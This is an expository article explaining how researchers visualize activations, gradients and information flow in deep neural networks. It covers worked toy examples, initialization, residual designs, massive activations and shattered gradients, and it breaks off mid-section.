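# Visualizing activations, gradients and information flow in very deep neural networks

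## What there is to see inside a deep network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a long series of layers, each a fairly simple calculation. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that these calculations use. The largest open models of 2026 contain trillions of these numbers, and a person who read them one by one would learn almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers instead turn numbers from inside the network into plots, heatmaps, synthetic images, diagrams and ranked lists of words.

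In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed the visualization of deep networks and found four motives for it: interpreting a model's decisions, debugging it, comparing it with others, and teaching people how networks work. Interpretation was the most common. They give much of the credit for popularizing such visualizations to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), though people were drawing neural networks long before that.

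### A network of single numbers

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most image classifiers that function is the rectifier, or ReLU, $\mathrm{relu}(x)=\max(x,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that take their inputs from the layer before, and "activation" can also mean the vector of a layer's outputs. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

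The loss is a single number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. A gradient is how much a chosen quantity, usually the loss or an output score, changes per small change in an input, an activation or a weight.

Consider a network of three layers with one unit each, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 2, and a ReLU in every unit. For an input of 2, the activations are 2 × 1.5 = 3, then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, then 1.5 × 2 = 3. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient at the output is the error, 3 − 2 = 1. The backward pass starts from that 1 and works towards the input, multiplying by each weight on the way.

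| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Activation (left to right) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gradient of the loss (right to left) | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

To check these figures, we can raise the layer-2 activation from 1.5 to 1.51. The output rises to 3.02 and the loss to about 0.52, so the loss increases by about twice as much as the activation.

Training also needs the gradient for each weight, which is the activation entering the weight times the gradient at the unit it feeds. This is 3 × 2 = 6 for the middle weight, 2 for the first and 1.5 for the last. A plain training step, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, therefore moves the middle weight furthest. The ReLU can block both activations and gradients. If the first weight were −1.5, the weighted sum would be −3 and every activation after it would be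 zero. No gradient would reach the first weight either, because a small change to a negative sum leaves a ReLU's output at zero.

Primer Computational Mathematics' *Vanishing Gradient 2* works through the same kind of one-unit-per-layer network and writes each factor in the chain as a weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. Gradients in deep networks tend to vanish or explode because a long product is very sensitive to the size of its factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.

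Real layers hold many units, so each factor becomes a matrix. The Jacobian of a block of layers is the matrix of gradients of every output with respect to every input. For a plain ReLU layer, it is the weight matrix with zeros in the rows of the switched-off units. The backward pass multiplies by one Jacobian after another, as the toy network multiplies by 2, 0.5 and 1.5. These matrices are too large to inspect whole. Kimi K3, a language model whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, passes vectors of 7,168 numbers between its layers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), so the Jacobian of one layer at one position in the text has over 51 million entries.

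### Image classifiers and language models

Most of the early pictures came from convolutional networks that classify images. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. It slides every filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. This produces a feature map for each filter, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus describe the standard layer as convolution followed by a ReLU and then, optionally, by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The network ends with a few fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and a final step that turns the scores into one probability per class.

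Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations so that their spread stays steady with depth. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers, uses the mean and spread of each channel over a batch of training examples. Most language models divide each vector by its root-mean-square size. Anyone plotting the size of activations has to know where these layers are, because a plot taken just after one mostly shows the effect of the normalisation.

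*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output: $y = F(x) + x$. The block only has to learn a correction $F$, and if no correction would help, training can push $F$ towards zero. The connection also helps preserve the gradient in the backward pass. In the toy network, a middle layer with a weight of 0.01 would shrink the gradient a hundredfold, but adding a residual connection changes the factor to 1.01. Signals can travel through each block or around it, so the number of possible routes grows very quickly with depth.

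The transformer, the design behind today's language models, depends on the same addition. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. For each position, attention computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to combine information from those positions. The MLP, a small network of ordinary units, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction of the next token.

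Because each step adds, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus all the additions so far: $h_n = h_0 + v_0 + \dots + v_{n-1}$, where $v_i = h_{i+1} - h_i$. A display can show the running total $h$ or the separate additions $v$, and the choice matters. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes language models whose layers use learned weights to select among the results of earlier layers. The largest weight in deep layers was about 0.2 when the candidates were running totals and about 0.6 when they were separate additions. This is probably because each running total is mostly a copy of the one before, which leaves little difference to select on.

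Some current models no longer have one simple stream. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka points out that DeepSeek V4 makes the residual path wider, while Kimi K3 adds weighted links between distant layers.

### How deep networks have become

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet photograph-classification contest in 2012 and set off the present interest in deep learning, had 8 layers of weights. Two years later Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested networks of 11 to 19 layers, now known as VGG after their Oxford group. Unstable gradients made the deeper ones hard to start, so they trained the 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the others. (They found afterwards that a better random starting point made this unnecessary.)

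Adding more layers then increased the error. On ImageNet, He and colleagues got 27.94% error from a plain network of 18 layers and 28.54% from one of 34. With residual connections, the deeper network did better, and its error fell to 25.03%. They also trained residual networks with 152 layers on ImageNet and with 110 and 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, residual connections cut the 110-layer network's error from above 60% to 6.43%. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty but had an error of 7.93%, which they attributed to overfitting on a small dataset. A few months later, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) revised the residual block so that signals travelled along the bypass unchanged, and reported 1,000-layer networks that trained easily and were more accurate.

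Language models have stayed well below that. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, keeps a running catalogue of open models, and these are among the deeper or larger ones in it:

| Model | Released | Layers | How the count works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (flagship) | April 2026 | 61 | attention and MLP together make one layer |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 108 | attention, Mamba (a substitute for attention) and MLP layers each count separately |
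| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 93 | attention and MLP together make one layer |
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 78 | attention and MLP together make one layer |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 78 | the middle 28 run twice, so each token passes through 106 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would have 186 layers if they were counted the way Nemotron's are. The same ambiguity affects any plot with "layer" on its horizontal axis. For GLM-5.4, a plot of weights should have 78 points and a plot of activations 106, because the repeated layers have the same weights on both passes but different inputs.

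There is also less to see at each layer of a deeper network, because the processing is divided among more layers and each one changes the signal less. Kaiming He and colleagues measured the spread of each layer's output in residual networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers and found smaller values in the deeper ones.

### Why the first layer can be seen directly

Weights are the one part of a network that a person might hope to inspect without running it, and in the first layer of an image classifier, looking at them is informative. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) gives the standard example, AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colour channels deep, so each can be viewed as a small colour image. A unit multiplies its filter by a patch of the photograph, pixel by pixel, and adds up the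 results. Among patches of equal overall strength, the one that looks like the filter gives the largest sum. A picture of the weights therefore shows what activates the unit most. The 96 pictures show mainly edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours.

Second-layer weights multiply first-layer activations rather than pixels, so their channels no longer correspond to colours. Shahroudnejad shows a second layer with 5 × 5 × 16 filters. Each filter can be printed as sixteen grey squares, but a bright spot in the seventh square means only that the filter responds strongly to whatever the seventh feature map detects at that position. Each further layer adds another step between the weights and the pixels, complicated by a ReLU or pooling operation. To show what a deep unit responds to in terms of pixels, researchers have to run the network. They can feed it images and keep those that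 activate the unit, pass a signal back down to the pixels, or search for an image that increases the activation.

Looking directly at first-layer filters was useful in early image networks. Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's filters showed very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. When they projected the second layer back to pixels, they also saw artefacts caused by the first layer's stride of four pixels. They reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to two pixels, and accuracy improved. Direct inspection became less informative when VGG adopted 3 × 3 filters throughout, because each first-layer filter was then an image of only nine pixels. In a language model, the first layer multiplies token vectors, so its weights don't correspond to pixels at all. The weights are easier to relate to something readable at the output, where the unembedding matrix links directions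 in the residual stream to words.

### Activations, gradients and flow

Besides weights, a display can show activations, gradients or flow (which earlier components affected which later ones). These are easy to confuse, but a unit with two inputs shows the difference. Suppose the unit adds the activations of units A and B, each with a weight of 1, and that on some input A is 0 and B is 3. An activation display shows that the unit's value is 3. A gradient display gives both A and B a score of 1, because a small change to either would change the unit's value by the same amount. Only a flow display shows that B contributed all of the 3 and A contributed none.

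Information flow is the hardest of these to obtain because the network does not normally store it. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, since a deep layer computes weights over at most nine earlier results before each attention or MLP part. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* plots weights of this kind, averaged over a million tokens, as heatmaps of depth against depth. The weights show only how much of an earlier result enters the mix, not how the later layer uses it.

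### Resolution and faithfulness

Two tests apply to every display: what it can tell apart, and whether it matches what drives the network's output.

The resolution of a display is the smallest thing it distinguishes, which depends on the kind of display. A heatmap distinguishes patches of pixels. The ImageNet networks of He and colleagues take in 224 × 224 pixels and end with 7 × 7 feature maps, so each cell of the last map corresponds to a 32 × 32 block of the photograph. Other displays distinguish single units, whole layers, or paths, which are particular routes through the layers. The finest recent ones aim to distinguish features, which are directions or learned components in activation space that stand for one recognisable property and may be spread over many units. A display can have fine resolution in one sense and coarse resolution in another. A saliency map, which marks how strongly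 each input pixel affects a chosen output, has a value for every pixel but combines the effects of all the layers. A plot of activation size per layer shows the layers separately but reduces thousands of units to one number.

Coarse displays can miss what a researcher is looking for. When the plain 34-layer network trained worse than the 18-layer one, He and colleagues found that its gradients were a healthy size and had to leave the cause for later work.

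Faithfulness is the degree to which a display matches what actually drives the output, regardless of whether people find the display clear. Hohman and colleagues cite a definition of an explanation as the set of human-readable features, such as pixels or words, that contributed to a particular decision. They also report a warning from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that an explanation can accompany a prediction without revealing how the model works. Researchers usually test faithfulness by ablation, which means removing a component or a direction and measuring how the output changes. For a heatmap, they can cover part of the input instead.

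Zeiler and Fergus ran an early check of this sort. They slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded, at each position, the activity in the strongest feature map of layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. When the square covered the structure that their visualization showed for that map, the map's activity dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the visualization was faithful to the feature map. However, the visualization did not necessarily show what the classifier relied on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

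## Plotting the size of activations and gradients at each layer

The oldest way to monitor a deep network's training is to plot a few statistics for each layer. A histogram shows how one layer's activations or gradients are distributed. A norm curve reduces them to one number per layer, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Plotting this norm against depth shows the whole network at one moment, while plotting it against training time shows the history of one layer. Many training programs also plot a single gradient norm for the entire network at every step.

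For *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) worked for nine months with three specialists in image networks. Besides the loss and the error rate, the specialists routinely watched plots of the distributions of weights, gradients and activations in each layer. They also tracked the size of each weight update relative to the weight itself, and expected this ratio to be around 0.001.

### Saturation, vanishing and explosion

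Many early networks used the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where today's networks use the ReLU. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5. In a chain of single units with weights of 1, ten layers therefore pass back at most $0.25^{10}$ of the gradient, about one millionth.

A sigmoid unit's slope is at most 0.25 and can be much smaller. A unit with an output of 0.99 has a slope of about 0.01, so ten layers of such units scale the gradient by about $10^{-20}$, ignoring the weights. These units are saturated, meaning that a change in their input barely changes their output. Weights of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but larger weights also tend to saturate units.

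Fleuret points out in *Parameter initialization* that the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the units are saturated or the weights are badly conditioned.

On a histogram of activations, saturation appears as a pile at the ends of the range (0 and 1 for a sigmoid, −1 and 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh). On a histogram of gradients, vanishing gradients appear as a spike at zero that gets narrower in layers closer to the input. Exploding gradients make the histogram wider in those layers, and they appear as sudden peaks when gradient size is plotted over training time. The usual protection is clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm passes a set limit. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* tracks the gradient norm over training in a 4-billion-parameter model. The norm exceeded a limit of 1 in 38.3% of training steps under one residual design and in 9.9% under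 the low-rank version.

### What the first systematic plots showed

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Most of their plots come from small synthetic images of one or two shapes, which are triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. At intervals during training, they fed the network the same 300 test images and plotted the mean and spread of each layer's activations.

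In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the activations of the last hidden layer dropped almost to 0 very early in training, while the other layers averaged above 0.5. The last layer only began to recover around epoch 100, and in a network with five hidden layers it never recovered.

They hypothesize that the last hidden layer at first carries nothing useful for the task, so the output layer does better by relying on its biases, the constants its units add to their sums. Training would then push the hidden activations towards 0. The tanh curve is steepest at an output of 0, so gradients pass freely, but the sigmoid curve is flat there, which cuts off the layers below from the gradient they need to become useful.

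In tanh networks, by contrast, the layers saturated one after another, from the first layer up, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

### Starting weights and normalisation

The same plots led to a better way of choosing the random starting weights. Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs of equal variance and its units are still in the straight part of their curve. Each unit's output then has $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$ times the variance of its inputs. The common recipe at the time drew weights evenly from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes that factor 1/3. The typical size of a signal therefore shrinks by $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58, at every layer, and gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back. For five equally wide layers, the relative sizes are:

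| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation entering the layer | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gradient at the layer's units | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Gradient for the layer's weights | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it and is the same at every layer. A plot of only the weight gradients, which are readily available in training programs, would not show that the signal was fading in both directions. Glorot and Bengio saw this pattern in their histograms and were surprised by it before they worked out the reason. With 50 layers, the row would still be level, at about $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

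To keep activations steady, $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$ should equal 1, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. To keep gradients steady, the same should hold with the number of outputs. The two conditions conflict when a layer's inputs and outputs differ in number, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

On the synthetic shapes, this initialization cut the test error of a five-layer tanh network from 27.15% to 15.60%. On CIFAR-10 photographs the gain was smaller, from 55.9% to 52.92%. Simonyan and Zisserman later found that it was also a better starting point for their VGG networks.

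However, a plot made at the start does not hold for the rest of the run. With the old initialization, gradients at first shrank towards the input, but this trend reversed soon after training started.

ReLU networks need a larger constant in the weight variance. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al.) found that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without the separate pre-training stage that deep networks had seemed to need. A ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever it is active, so it doesn't saturate for large positive inputs. But it sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves the mean square of the signal. With $\mathrm{Var}(W) = 1/n$, thirty such layers would shrink the signal's root mean square to about 0.00003 of its original value. He initialisation, which Kaiming He et al. proposed in 2015, doubles the variance to $2/n$ to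 compensate.

Initialisation only sets the sizes of activations and gradients at the first step. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, corrects them throughout training. After normalising each channel, it applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Together with ReLUs and residual connections, batch normalisation made the vanishing gradients seen in earlier networks rare in image classifiers.

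### Following single filters and single errors

A ReLU unit stops learning if its weighted sum is negative for every input, because it then receives no gradient. A histogram of the layer won't reveal these dead units, because healthy ReLU units also output zero for many inputs.

Liu and colleagues built DeepTracker to examine the individual filters within each layer. They trained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers of weights, on ImageNet for 1.2 million steps and saved its weights and gradients every 1,600 steps, which took about a terabyte. Saving the activations for every validation image would have taken far too much storage. DeepTracker draws a small chart for each layer, which the user can unfold into a grid with one row per filter and one column per saved step. The colour of each cell shows how much the filter changed.

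In the grid for the first layer, two of the 64 rows kept one colour because those filters had not changed during training. The specialists suspected that the filters had died because the learning rate was too high at the start. Switching both off did not affect accuracy, while switching off other randomly chosen filters in that layer caused a few thousand more errors on the validation images. The specialists removed the two filters, which made the network slightly faster.

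In one middle layer, a few filters kept changing strongly long after the others had settled, and they appeared in the grid as long dark lines. Switching them off made no difference to overall performance either, and the specialists never fully explained them. A striking row in the grid is therefore a reason to run an ablation, but the grid alone can't show whether the filter affects performance.

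*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) breaks the gradient down by where it came from. The tool is for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. Such a network is 25 steps deep when unrolled over 25 characters. Each step makes a prediction and has its own error. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the gradients from all these errors, but RNNbow keeps them separate and draws a stacked bar for each step, in which each segment is the gradient from one later error. This takes more computation, growing with the square of the sequence length, so the team recorded these gradients for only one batch in a hundred.

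They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the source code of the Linux kernel. The gradient from a wrong character faded to almost nothing within two to five characters. Early in training, the bars consisted mostly of errors from the same step or the next two. More distant errors later took up a larger share, so a user could see that the network was slowly learning longer dependencies. One of the largest gradients came from a "for" loop, where the network had predicted the letter "a" instead of an opening bracket.

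RNNbow averages over all 100 hidden units and handles only one layer. Cashman and colleagues doubted that stacked bars would work for even a dozen layers, and image networks already had more than a hundred.

### The growing residual stream of a transformer

In most language models the norm of the residual stream rises steadily with depth, and this is normal. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why with a simple derivation. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$, or 8 after 64 layers. To overwrite the stream at that depth, a layer must produce an output about eight times as long as the first layer's, and trained models do produce larger outputs in later layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains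 that the stream grows faster if the added vectors partly point the same way.

Growth in the stream does little harm in the forward pass because most language models are "pre-norm", meaning that each block normalises its own copy of the stream before using it. If the stream doubles in size, the block's input stays the same, but the gradient the block sends back is halved because the backward pass also divides by the size of the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's size as having almost no effect in the forward pass but an important one in the backward pass.

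The gradient curve of a pre-norm model also slopes in the opposite direction to that of an old sigmoid network. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the output size and gradient of each block in several transformers. In the pre-norm model, the gradients are disproportionately large in the early layers and shrink towards the output.

A plot of forward activations alone can miss serious instability. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) examines an unstable training run of a transformer without normalisation layers. The residual stream stayed finite and far below the largest number the hardware format could hold. But in block 10, the largest raw attention score reached 40,000, and the estimated sensitivity of attention to small changes in its input was about 390,000. The instability came from the backward pass through the deep attention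 blocks.

Designers have several ways to flatten the forward curve. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists methods that shrink each block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$ at layer $\ell$, and others that also normalise the block's output. The older "post-norm" method normalises the stream after every addition. This keeps the forward curve level, but *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) warns that it may bring back vanishing gradients.

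### Massive activations

A few enormous numbers can dominate any of these plots. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A norm squares every number before adding them up, so that one activation contributes as much as about 170 million activations of median size.

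Sun and colleagues therefore plotted the three largest magnitudes and the median at each layer, instead of a norm. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear suddenly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. They always occur in the same two dimensions of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations build up over many layers.

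To test whether these values matter, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, and accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
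| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. The model depends on the massive values, but it works just as well when they are the same for every text, so they behave like fixed biases. The most prominent feature of a norm curve therefore comes from activations that the model needs but that carry almost no information about the input.

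Massive activations mainly affect attention. In the layers after they appear, other tokens direct most of their attention to the few tokens that hold them. When Sun and colleagues gave a model separate learned parameters to receive this attention, it trained without developing massive activations. They may also stabilise training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) compares the size of a token's vector with the gradient at the same place and finds that normalisation shrinks the gradient more when the vector is larger, because it divides the gradient by the vector's size. The effect is strongest on the tokens where attention had amplified the gradient most.

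### Plots that argue for a new residual design

Since late 2025, researchers have routinely used per-layer plots to argue for changing the residual connection. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. At every layer, a learned matrix mixes the streams, and each block reads from a weighted combination of them and writes back to all of them. An ordinary residual connection carries its input forward unchanged, but here the input is multiplied by the mixing matrix at each layer, and the product of these matrices can grow or shrink with depth.

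In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted how much the forward signal and gradient could grow across layers in models with 27 billion parameters. They multiplied the mixing matrices across layers, then took the largest absolute row sum as the worst-case growth of the forward signal and the largest absolute column sum as that of the gradient. The ideal value for both is 1. In plain hyper-connections, the gain peaked near 3,000, and the loss and gradient norm jumped together around training step 12,000. An average gain of 1.14 per step over 60 mixing steps is enough to produce a peak like that, so no single layer has to look alarming.

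Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this problem by allowing only mixing matrices with no negative entries in which every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix redistributes the signal among the streams and leaves the total unchanged. If two streams hold the values 1 and 3, mixing them 70 to 30 gives 1.6 and 2.4, which still add to 4. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property. In practice, the program rescales the rows and columns 20 times, which satisfies the constraint only approximately, so the gain still rose to about 1.6.

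| 27-billion-parameter model | Peak gain | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 1 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 22.0 |
| Plain hyper-connections | about 3,000 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 26.4 |
| mHC | about 1.6 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 26.0 |

The gain plot was good evidence about the instability, since it showed a cause that the constraint then removed. But it was a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. The run with the high peak beat the ordinary model on all three tests and scored slightly higher than mHC on MATH.

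DeepSeek later used mHC in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, modifies mHC further to stop activation outliers from building up across layers. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) applies the same kind of plot to mHC itself. It reports column sums of up to 2.0 in single mHC layers and an overall gain that still rises with depth, and proposes a constraint that holds exactly. Having several streams also makes plots harder to compare with older ones, since a norm "at layer 20" could refer to one stream or to all four. More broadly, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't carry over directly.

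A second family of designs lets each layer select from earlier results. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way. As Raschka explains, they compared it with a second model of the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same amount of text but with ordinary residual connections. They report that the first model had more even output sizes and gradients across depth and did better on every test they ran.

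It is less clear that this evenness improved the results. Zheng and colleagues trained smaller models, of 12 to 36 layers, and found that the less resource-intensive "block" version of Attention Residuals had very uneven output sizes from block to block, while the full version did not. Yet at 36 layers their validation losses were almost equal, at 2.5921 for the better of two block versions and 2.5920 for the full version. The ordinary pre-norm model's loss was well above both, at 2.6213.

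### What a norm leaves out

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have a norm of 5, but they are at right angles, so a step along one makes no progress in the direction of the other. This matters because training averages the gradients of many examples. The average of a hundred gradients of norm 5 has a norm of 5 if they all point the same way, but only 0.5 if they are all at right angles to one another. A plot of the individual norms would look the same in both cases.

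The gradients in a deep network can therefore keep a reasonable size at every layer and still differ almost randomly between very similar inputs. Researchers call such gradients shattered. Shattering is one possible explanation for why the plain 34-layer network of He and colleagues trained poorly.

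## Why gradients turn to noise as networks deepen

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues first described shattered gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). Shattering is hard to see in an ordinary network because its inputs have thousands of dimensions and each training step averages over a batch of them. So they built a network whose gradient can be plotted on a simple graph.

### One number in, one number out

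Balduzzi and colleagues tested a network that takes in one number and outputs another, with 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer and random weights, as it would have before training. They fed in 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 and plotted the gradient of the output with respect to the input at each one. The gradient jumps wherever a rectifier switches on or off. Without rectifiers, the output would change at the same rate everywhere, so the graph would be a horizontal line.

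For one hidden layer, the graph wanders up and down, but neighbouring points stay close together. In this network, unit $i$ is on when the input $x$ is above a threshold $b_i$, and the gradient is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{i:\,x > b_i} w_i$$

As $x$ increases, units switch on one after another, and each adds a random weight to the gradient. The gradient therefore follows a random walk, which engineers call brown noise, after Brownian motion.

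With 24 layers, the graph looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the last. Neighbouring inputs differ by less than 0.02, but their gradients have almost no correlation. The graph for a 50-layer residual network falls between the two, jagged but with visible structure. Averages over 20 runs showed the same pattern, with the correlation between nearby gradients falling quickly with depth in plain networks and more slowly in residual ones.

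### Counting the paths that two inputs share

Balduzzi and colleagues then worked out how fast the correlation should fall. Their proof treats the gradient as the sum of the weights of the active paths through the network. A path contains one unit from each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. It is active for a given input only if every unit on it is on.

Because the starting weights are random with a mean of zero, the weights of two different paths are uncorrelated. If we multiply the gradients at two inputs and average over many random networks, only paths that are active for both inputs contribute, so we can find the average by counting those paths.

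Suppose there are $L$ layers of $N$ units. With He initialisation, the average squared weight of a path is $(2/N)^L$. If each input switches on half the units in every layer, it has $(N/2)^L$ active paths. If a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, as they would be if coin tosses decided, the inputs share $(N/4)^L$ paths. This gives

$$\text{variance} = \left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

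The variance, which reflects the typical size of the gradient, stays at 1 however deep the network is, but the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. After 10 layers, the correlation is 1/1,024.

A residual connection adds a path around each block that is always open for both inputs. Each layer now multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the variance grows as $2^L$ and the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$. The correlation falls more slowly than it does without residual connections, but still exponentially.

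Batch normalisation makes a much larger difference. As in a pre-norm transformer, the signal on the bypass grows with depth while each block's input is normalised, so later blocks add relatively less. Layer $l$ multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/l$ and the covariance by about $1 + 1/(2l)$. Both factors approach 1 in deep layers, and the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$. Some designs also multiply each block's output by a constant $\beta$, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, before adding it to the bypass. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$.

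This last formula is accurate only for very deep networks. For 100 layers and a $\beta$ of 0.1, it gives a correlation of 1, as if depth had no effect, while Balduzzi and colleagues predict 0.7. In the table, the 100-layer figures for normalised networks are their predictions, and the 10-layer ones come from multiplying the exact factors in their proof.

| Correlation between gradients at two inputs | 10 layers | 100 layers |
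|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.7 |

The assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs in a pair holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without it, this fraction rises with depth, and by layer 50 of a plain network each unit is either active for every input or inactive for every input, which makes the network almost linear. Batch normalisation restores the nonlinearity, but in a plain network it also destroys the similarity between the activation patterns of nearby inputs.

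Two nearly identical photographs will share far more than a quarter of their units, so the figures in the table don't apply to them, but the same counting method does. If two inputs share 99% of their active units in every layer, the correlation is $0.99^L$, which is 0.61 after 50 layers. If they share 90%, it is 0.005. Whether a tiny change to a photograph scrambles the gradient depends on how many units the change switches on or off, which the theorems don't determine.

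### Does shattering make deep networks hard to train?

Balduzzi and colleagues tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on real images, using batches of 256 CIFAR-10 pictures. In the two-layer networks, groups of pictures had visibly similar gradients. These groups disappeared with depth in the plain networks but remained in a 50-layer residual network. Relative to the spread of the individual gradients, the average gradient over a batch also shrank much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones, as we should expect if the gradients increasingly cancel each other out.

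They also tried to remove the shattering and see whether deep plain networks would then train. Their "looks linear" initialisation uses rectifiers in pairs, one for the positive part of a signal and one for the negative part, with mirrored weights:

$$W\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - W\,\mathrm{relu}(-x) = Wx$$

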